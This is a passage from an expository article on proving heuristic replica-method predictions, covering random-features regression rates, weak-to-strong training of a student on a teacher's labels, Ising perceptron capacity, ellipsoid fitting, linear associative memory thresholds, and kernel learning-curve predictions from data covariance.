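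Defilippis and colleagues assume eigenvalues s_k = k^(−α) with α > 1 and target coefficients a_k² = k^(−1−2αr). A larger r means that the target depends more on the leading functions, and r = 1/2 is the boundary at which it belongs to the space of functions associated with the kernel. They let the penalty and the number of features vary as powers of n,

$$\lambda = n^{1-\ell}, \qquad p = n^q ,$$

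and work out how fast the formula decays. Everything depends on m, the smallest of 1, q and ℓ/α. The fit resolves about n^m of the functions φ_k, so the three candidates for m are the limits set by the samples, the features and the penalty. The variance decays like n^(−(1−m)), and the squared bias like the slower of

$$n^{-2\alpha m\min(r,1)} \quad\text{and}\quad n^{-q - m(2\alpha\min(r,1/2)-1)} .$$

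The table gives the outcome for α = 2 and r = 1/2 with noisy labels.

| Penalty λ | Features p | Excess risk | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(1/3) | n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | Bias and variance balance |
| n^(1/3) | n^(1/4) | n^(−1/2) | Too few features |
| n^(2/3) | n^(1/3) | n^(−1/3) | Too much penalty |
| 1 | n | n^(−1/2) | Variance |
| 1/n | n^(3/2) | Doesn't decay | The model fits the noise |

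The rate in the top row is the best that any method can guarantee for such targets. Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco showed in 2017 that n^(2/3) features are enough to reach it. According to the formula, n^(1/3) features are enough, and fewer are not. With a million samples, ignoring constants, that is 100 features instead of 10,000.

These rates describe the formula, and the theorem carries them over to the actual error only when its error bound vanishes, which requires a penalty that isn't too small. With at least as many features as samples, ℓ can be at most about α + 1/12. This is slightly past ℓ = α, where the penalty stops mattering and the training error becomes a vanishing fraction of the test error. The theorem therefore covers models that nearly interpolate their data, but not much smaller penalties or λ = 0. With fewer features than samples, the limit on ℓ is about q(α + 1/16),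 except when α is very close to 1.

The proof also looks incomplete for smoother targets, those with r > 1/2. The theorem's constant depends on the ratio of sums that has to stay bounded, but a calculation in the paper's appendix shows that for these targets the ratio grows without limit as n grows. This growth multiplies the error bound by an unspecified amount, so getting from the formula to the actual error seems to need another argument. Nothing in the simulations suggests that the exponents are wrong there.

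The models of Bahri and of Maloney and their co-workers avoid this gap. Their target coefficients correspond to r = (1 − 1/α)/2, which is below 1/2, and their features are Gaussian, so the concentration condition also holds. With little noise and a small penalty, the formula gives an excess risk of order n^(−(α−1)) or p^(−(α−1)), whichever is larger. The theorem therefore proves the power law in samples and features for these models, at least for penalties that shrink no faster than the limits above. For nonlinear features, the same exponents depend on the concentration condition, and laws in computing time need a separate analysis of the training algorithm.

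### A model trained on another model's labels

Theorems of this kind can be reused. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the 2024 theorem, studies two models trained in sequence. The teacher learns from noisy labelled data, and the student then trains only on fresh inputs that the teacher has labelled. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student outperforms its teacher, as it did in 2023 when researchers trained a version of GPT-4 on labels from a version of GPT-2.

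The 2024 theorem gives the teacher's error directly, but not the student's. The student is trained on the teacher's fitted function, which is random, while its error is measured against the original target. This introduces new products of matrices, which need their own equivalents. The 2026 paper derives a formula for the student's error and proves a non-asymptotic bound on the formula's error under the same concentration condition. Ruben and colleagues, however, assume the corresponding equivalence in their result on averages of several random-features models.

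The student's exponents depend on how the teacher fell short:

- If the teacher had the best possible penalty and enough features, the student can't improve on its exponent.
- If variance dominates the teacher's error, a student with a well-chosen penalty and size always achieves a better exponent. The teacher's fitted noise lies largely along functions with small eigenvalues, and a larger penalty suppresses these.
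- If bias dominates, the student improves the exponent only in some cases.

In some cases, such as the bottom row of the table, the student reaches the best possible rate even though the teacher's error doesn't shrink as its data grow. An earlier analysis of ridgeless linear regression found that training on a teacher's labels could lower the error but never change the exponent, so the improved exponent here comes from the penalty and the number of features.

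## How often have the heuristic predictions been right?

Simon and colleagues' random-features formula was proved about a year after they proposed it. Other predictions from the same methods took decades to prove, and a few turned out to be wrong. The table lists thirteen predictions. Several come from outside regression, because physicists have also used the replica method to ask whether a vector or a matrix can satisfy n random constraints at once.

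| Prediction | Year | Proof or refutation | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, assuming replica symmetry | 1975 | Negative entropy, 1975 | Wrong |
| The same energy, from Parisi's formula | 1979 | One bound in 2003, the matching bound in 2006 | Correct |
| Capacity of a perceptron with real weights | 1988 | 2002–2003 | Correct for margins of zero or more |
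| Capacity of a perceptron with ±1 weights, assuming replica symmetry: 1.27 | 1988 | Counting argument | Wrong |
| The same capacity, corrected: 0.833 | 1989 | Conditional bounds in 2018 and 2024, conditions verified in 2026 | Correct |
| Support vector machines on Gaussian features | 1999 | 2021 | Correct |
| Factorising a noisy matrix of high rank | 2014 | 2021 | Inexact |
| Kernel regression, any target | 2020 | 2024 | Correct if the features concentrate |
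| Random features, any kernel eigenvalues | 2023 | 2024 | Correct if the features concentrate |
| Ellipsoid fitting: threshold at n = d²/4 | 2024 | 2026 | Correct |
| Linear associative memory: threshold at n log n/d² = 1/2 | 2026 | 2026 | Correct |
| The same memory with a matrix of limited rank | 2026 | 2026, for a simplified model | Half proved for the original model |
| Lowest training error in multi-index models | 2026 | None | Open |

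Eight of these predictions are now theorems in the stated settings, and three are wrong. The bottom two are still at least partly open.

### Spin glasses and perceptrons

Parisi's formula for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model was proved 27 years after he proposed it. Guerra's interpolation argument gave the upper bound in 2003, and Michel Talagrand proved the matching lower bound in 2006.

Gardner asked how many random patterns a perceptron can store. Take n Gaussian inputs x_i with random ±1 labels. Flipping the sign of every input labelled −1 doesn't change the distribution, so the perceptron stores all the patterns if some weight vector w of length one satisfies x_i·w ≥ k for every i, where k is a safety margin. The capacity is the largest n/d at which such a vector exists. Gardner's answer was

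$$\frac nd = \frac{1}{\langle (k-t)_+^2\rangle} = \frac{1}{(1+k^2)\,\Phi(k)+k\,\varphi(k)},$$

where t is a standard Gaussian variable with density φ and distribution function Φ, and the subscript + replaces negative numbers by zero. The capacity is 2 at k = 0 and 0.52 at k = 1. Thomas Cover had already proved the value 2 in 1965 by a counting argument, so Gardner's calculation had one known case to agree with.

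In *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron*, Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024) credit the proof of the underlying volume formula to Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi. Gaussian comparison gives the capacity more quickly by reducing the question to whether ‖(k + g)₊‖ is smaller than ‖h‖, where g and h are vectors of n and d independent Gaussians. The squared norms are close to n⟨(k − t)₊²⟩ and d, and setting them equal gives Gardner's formula. In *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, Huang (2024) notes that the proofs for k ≥ 0 all use the convexity of the problem.

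### The capacity of 0.833

If every weight must be +1 or −1, the problem is no longer convex. Gardner and Bernard Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation gave a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, but the capacity cannot exceed 1. At zero margin, a fixed sign vector satisfies all n constraints with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2^d sign vectors, so the expected number of solutions is 2^(d−n), which tends to zero as d grows if the load n/d is fixed above 1. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead calculated the load at which the replica-symmetric entropy, the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, reaches zero, and got 0.833.

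Below n = d, the expected number of solutions is misleading because rare data sets with very many solutions dominate it, as they dominated the average of Z. In 1998 Jeong Han Kim and James Roche lowered the rigorous upper bound from 1 to 0.9963. Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered it to 0.847 by completing an argument that Krauth and Mézard had sketched. The argument tests one replica prediction using another replica formula, which Shcherbina and Tirozzi had proved. At n = 0.847d, their theorem implies that typically at most a share of about e^(−0.6936d) of the sphere satisfies all the constraints. The constraints have no preferred direction, so each of the 2^d = e^(0.6931d) sign vectors has at most about that chance of being a solution. The exponents differ by only 0.0004d (the note gives 0.002d), but this is enough to make the expected number of solutions tend to zero.

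A proof that reaches 0.833 has to remove the influence of the rare data sets. Jian Ding and Nike Sun did this for the lower bound in 2018 by conditioning on the iterates of a message-passing algorithm, which approximate the average of all the solutions. Once that average is fixed, counting pairs of solutions is informative. Their proof assumes that a function of one variable, which describes how the number of pairs grows with d at each degree of similarity, is negative except at two known points.

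Huang proved the matching upper bound by first picking the average solution and an accompanying vector for the constraints, then drawing data consistent with both. Anything exponentially unlikely in this *planted model* is also unlikely in the real one. Computing the expected number of solutions in the planted model reduces to a problem in two variables, and the proof assumes that an explicit function of these variables is never positive. Plots suggested that the function reaches its maximum of zero at a single point, but nobody had proved this.

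Shmalo verified both assumptions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (July 2026) using interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds instead of rounded numbers. Huang's condition was harder to verify because it covers an infinite plane and the function approaches zero again far from its maximum, so checking a finite grid would not be enough. Shmalo changed coordinates to map the plane into a bounded region, checked that region cell by cell, and proved that near the maximum an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray. This proves the capacity of 0.833 for Gaussian patterns and for the ±1 patterns that Krauth and Mézard studied.

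Two AI systems did most of this work. Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical ideas and wrote most of the code, while OpenAI's Codex audited the argument and completed the remaining checks. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics. Interval arithmetic protects against rounding errors but not against wrong formulas. Independent cross-checks caught two wrong formulas, one of which had a sign error. Some constants in the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper also failed the interval check, but the corrected constants still gave the required inequality.

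### Fitting an ellipsoid to random points

Fitting an ellipsoid centred at the origin through n standard Gaussian points x_1, …, x_n in d dimensions requires a symmetric matrix S without negative eigenvalues such that x_iᵀSx_i = d for every i. S has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so there is no solution when n is larger than that. Between 2011 and 2013, James Saunderson and his co-authors conjectured from numerical experiments that the true threshold is n = d²/4. At d = 100 that is 2,500 points, about half the number of free entries.

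In this case, the threshold was known before the replica calculation. Antoine Maillard and Dmitriy Kunisky published that calculation in 2024, and it also gave d²/4. It predicts the distribution of the eigenvalues of a typical solution, and that half of the ellipsoid's axes become infinitely long at the threshold. It also predicts where standard constructions fail. For example, the solution S with the smallest sum of squared entries should stop being a valid ellipsoid at n = d²/10.

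The number also has a geometric explanation. If the matrices x_ix_iᵀ − I were Gaussian with the same covariance, the question would be whether a random subspace meets the cone of matrices without negative eigenvalues. It does when the number of points is below the cone's *statistical dimension*, a measure of its size that equals d(d + 1)/4. In 2025 Afonso Bandeira and Maillard proved that this Gaussian replacement is valid if the points may miss the surface by a small average amount and the eigenvalues of S are bounded.

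Misiakiewicz and Wen (2026), in *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting*, removed both restrictions. With probability tending to one, an exact fit exists if n/d² stays below 1/4 and none exists if it stays above. Their proof that no fit exists above the threshold, like the conditional Gaussian model for quadratic features, keeps the few largest eigenvalues of S and their eigenvectors unchanged and makes the Gaussian replacement only for the remainder. Below the threshold, they also show that some fit has all its eigenvalues between two positive constants. The theorem confirms the threshold predicted by the replica method, but not the predicted eigenvalue distribution of a typical fit.

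### Linear associative memory

An *associative memory* returns a stored item when given its key. In the linear version, keys v₁, …, v_n and targets u₁, …, u_n are independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the memory is a d×d matrix W. It retrieves target i if u_i·Wv_i is larger than u_j·Wv_i for every other j. Theorists study it as a minimal model of how language models store facts and want to know the largest n for which some W retrieves all n targets.

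For a fixed W, each key finds its target with probability 1/n, so if the keys were independent, all n would succeed with probability e^(−n log n). Since W has d² adjustable entries, a counting argument suggests that the threshold occurs at a constant value of n log n/d².

To find the constant, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a simpler *decoupled* model. In the original problem, all the keys compete for the same targets, which makes even the average volume of solutions hard to compute. In the decoupled model, each key has its own independent list of competitors. Their replica calculation, which assumes replica symmetry, finds the volume of matrices that retrieve everything. As n log n/d² rises to 1/2, the overlap between two random solutions tends to one and the volume of solutions shrinks to zero.

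Gardner's formula shows where the 1/2 comes from. If W is rescaled so that wrong scores have variance one, the largest of the n wrong scores is about √(2 log n), and the correct score must exceed it. Each key therefore acts like a constraint on a perceptron with d² weights and margin k = √(2 log n). For large k, the formula gives a capacity of about 1/k², so n/d² ≈ 1/(2 log n).

The classical recipe, which sets W to the sum of the products u_iv_iᵀ, stores only a quarter as many associations. Its correct scores fluctuate as much as the wrong ones, so the weakest correct score is about √(2 log n) below the average correct score, and that average must be twice as high to compensate. With an optimal matrix, nearly all correct scores are just above the largest wrong score.

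Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked on the original problem in parallel. The first version of their paper, from May, proved upper and lower bounds that didn't meet and conjectured the same constant. A version dated 19 August proves it. To show that n log n/d² below 1/2 is enough, they use the classical recipe on most of the coordinates and then repair the few failed associations with a small reserved block. For the other direction they look for positive weights c_ij such that

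$$\sum_{i\ne j} c_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)\,v_i^\top = 0 .$$

If such weights exist, no W can succeed, because retrieval requires every number (u_i − u_j)·Wv_i to be positive, but their weighted sum would be zero. Barnfield and colleagues prove that above the threshold such weights exist with probability tending to one. They write that working with ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 helped them sharpen both of their earlier bounds to the exact constant.

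Building on that approach, Giorlandino and colleagues proved the threshold for the decoupled model, including when W has limited rank. Claude Opus 5.5 generated the first version of this proof, and the three researchers checked it and improved the presentation. They had done the replica calculation without AI. The threshold is 0.46 if the rank is d/2 and 0.31 if it is d/4. Limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex, so replica symmetry is a much less secure assumption, but the replica-symmetric threshold is still exact. For the original model, they proved that the number of associations given by the threshold can be stored, but not that it is the maximum.

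Simulations could not have settled the constant. In both papers, the memories stored noticeably more than the limit allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is at

$$d^2 \approx n\,(2\log n - 3\log\log n),$$

based on a simpler model in which all the n² pairs of keys and targets are replaced by independent Gaussian vectors. Ignoring all smaller terms, this puts the threshold at the following values of n log n/d².

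| Associations n | Threshold in n log n/d² |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.84 |
| One million | 0.70 |
| 10¹² | 0.61 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.52 |

The threshold would come within 2 per cent of 1/2 only when n is about 10²⁰⁰, so extrapolating from sizes that can be simulated requires assuming a form for the correction. Barnfield and colleagues' simulations fit the conjectured form well, giving a slope of −2.97 compared with −3 in the formula, but the form itself came from theory.

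Barnfield and colleagues also studied a weaker form of retrieval, in which each correct score only has to beat the average of the top fraction r of its competitors. The number of associations can then grow like d², without the logarithmic factor. Gardner's formula again gives the critical value of n/d², with k equal to the average of the top fraction r of a Gaussian distribution. At r = 0.15 the critical value is 0.29, and simulations at d = 600 agree closely. The slow logarithmic corrections disappear because the condition no longer involves a maximum over n competitors.

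### Failures and open cases

A negative entropy showed that the replica-symmetric answer for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model was wrong, and an elementary count ruled out the capacity of 1.27. The third failure, in matrix factorisation, took longer to find. The task there is to recover two random matrices from a noisy version of their product. Physicists' formulas for the best possible error are correct when the rank of the product stays fixed as the matrices grow. For a rank that grows in proportion to the size, Yoshiyuki Kabashima and co-workers derived a solution in 2014 with both the replica and the cavity methods.

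Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, showed that this solution is not exact, because it omits correlations that the product structure creates. Each entry of the product is a sum of many terms and is close to Gaussian, but the entries are not jointly close to Gaussian. For example, a 200×200 product of rank 100 has 100 singular values equal to zero, whereas a matrix of independent Gaussian entries has none. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2014 paper. The 2021 paper gives a systematic way to compute the corrections and checks it on the simpler problem of removing noise from such a product, where an optimal method was already known.

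Nobody knows yet whether Montanari and Zhou's conjecture about multi-index models is right. In these models, the label depends on a few unknown projections of the input, and the trained model also uses a few projections, as a small neural network does. The conjecture is a Parisi-type formula for the lowest training error that any choice of weights can reach, but their theorems cover only a message-passing algorithm. In an example with a mismatched activation function, gradient descent came close to the training and test errors predicted for that algorithm. This supports the theorems but is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because gradient descent may never get near the global minimum.

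### How much weight the record can bear

Convexity separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones better than any other property in the table. Six of the eight proved predictions concern convex problems: the perceptron with real weights, support vector machines, kernel regression, random features, ellipsoids and associative memory. All three wrong predictions concern non-convex problems, for which two other predictions have held up fully and two remain at least partly open. The two that held up, Parisi's formula and the value 0.833, both replaced wrong answers from simpler replica calculations and survived decades of scrutiny.

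The mistakes came from assuming too simple a pattern of overlaps or from treating dependent quantities as jointly Gaussian, not from the steps mathematicians object to most, which are the continuation to m = 0 and the swapping of limits. The Gaussian assumption can also give wrong predictions for convex problems, as Gaussian equivalence did for some quadratic targets.

The table overstates the method's reliability because mathematicians choose to prove predictions that they believe and have tools for. A failed attempt to prove a wrong formula usually goes unpublished, and nobody keeps a list of the replica calculations that no one has tried to check. Six out of six for convex problems, together with the arguments for replica symmetry in those problems, is good evidence that the next convex prediction will be right, but doesn't make it certain. The table includes too few non-convex problems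 to estimate a success rate for them.

The record may become a fairer sample of heuristic predictions if proofs become easier, because mathematicians could then test formulas they have no strong reason to believe. In the table, the wait for a proof was 27 years for Parisi's formula and 37 for the binary perceptron, but only months for associative memory. AI systems contributed substantially to three of the proofs completed in July and August 2026.

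Agreement between two derivations is weaker evidence that they are correct if they share an assumption. The replica and cavity solutions for matrix factorisation agreed, but both were wrong. Bordelon and colleagues' two derivations for kernel regression contained the same error in how they divided the test error among the features. For associative memory, the decoupled model and Barnfield and colleagues' simpler model both remove the dependence that shared targets create, so their agreement on 1/2 couldn't show that the dependence could be ignored.

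Giorlandino and colleagues tested that point by simulating the original and decoupled models at the same sizes, and the accuracy curves were indistinguishable. Simulation was the right tool here because both models have nearly the same finite-size error, which cancels in the comparison. Comparing a simulation with an infinite-size formula is a much weaker test when the corrections shrink as slowly as 1/log n.

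Whether a simulation can detect an error in a formula depends on the size of the error, the finite-size correction and the statistical noise. A simulation would immediately expose a prediction of 1.27 when the true value is 0.833. The spin glass's replica-symmetric energy was close enough to the true energy to pass such a test in a small system. For ellipsoids, the finite-size corrections were small enough that numerical experiments found the exact threshold more than a decade before the proof. For the binary perceptron, an exhaustive search has to consider up to 2^d weight vectors, so it is practical only for small d. Learning curves for ridge regression are among the easiest to check by simulation, except near the interpolation threshold.

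### An unproved formula in use

The kernel-regression formula can be useful before anyone proves that it applies. It needs the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which researchers usually estimate by diagonalising a large kernel matrix. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid that step by guessing the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the covariance matrix of the raw images.

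Their guess applies to kernels that don't change when all inputs are rotated together. Expand such a kernel in powers of x·x′, with coefficient c_ℓ/ℓ! for the ℓ-th power, and let γ₁, γ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the data's covariance. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then products of Hermite polynomials in the principal directions, and the eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is

$$c_\ell\,\gamma_1^{a_1}\gamma_2^{a_2}\cdots, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + \dots = \ell,$$

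where a_i is the degree in direction i. For a Gaussian kernel of width one, all the c_ℓ are equal. If the first direction has variance 0.2 and the tenth has variance 0.01, the quadratic function of the first direction has relative eigenvalue 0.04 and the linear function of the tenth has 0.01. So kernel regression should learn the quadratic function with fewer samples.

Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves for several kernels on photographs from CIFAR-5m and ImageNet and on house numbers from SVHN. The predictions matched both the measured errors and the number of samples needed to reach a given error well. They needed only the data covariance for artificial polynomial targets, but for real labels they also had to estimate the target's coefficients from labelled images, so the prediction was not made entirely in advance.

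They list what they assumed without proof:

- The images behave like Gaussian vectors with the same covariance.
- A function of x·x′ alone can replace the kernel.
- The guessed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are exact. They prove this only for Gaussian data, and only in limits such as a very wide kernel.
- Their procedure recovers the target's true coefficients.
- The kernel's features can be replaced by Gaussian ones.
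- The sample is large enough for the limiting formula to be accurate.

The 2024 kernel theorem justifies the last two assumptions for features that concentrate, but nobody has shown that photographs satisfy its conditions. The first assumption is the most surprising, because pixels are plainly not Gaussian. The accuracy of the predictions seems to depend on how Gaussian the leading principal components look. They look nearly Gaussian in CIFAR-10, less so in handwritten digits, and not at all in a table of mushroom attributes, and the predictions get worse in that order.

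The list also shows what a user needs to check. The predicted eigenvalues were inaccurate when Karkada and colleagues made the Gaussian kernel too narrow. For the Laplace kernel, which has a cusp where x = x′, the guess worked only if the data varied in enough directions, and an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough. The Laplace kernel's coefficients c_ℓ also grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues eventually increase without limit, so the team cut off the expansion at degree 5 to 10. This cutoff has no rigorous justification, but the predictions remained accurate.

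They leave a proof for real images as an open problem. Such a proof would need a mathematical condition that photographs can be shown to satisfy and that is strong enough to control the errors of all six steps together.
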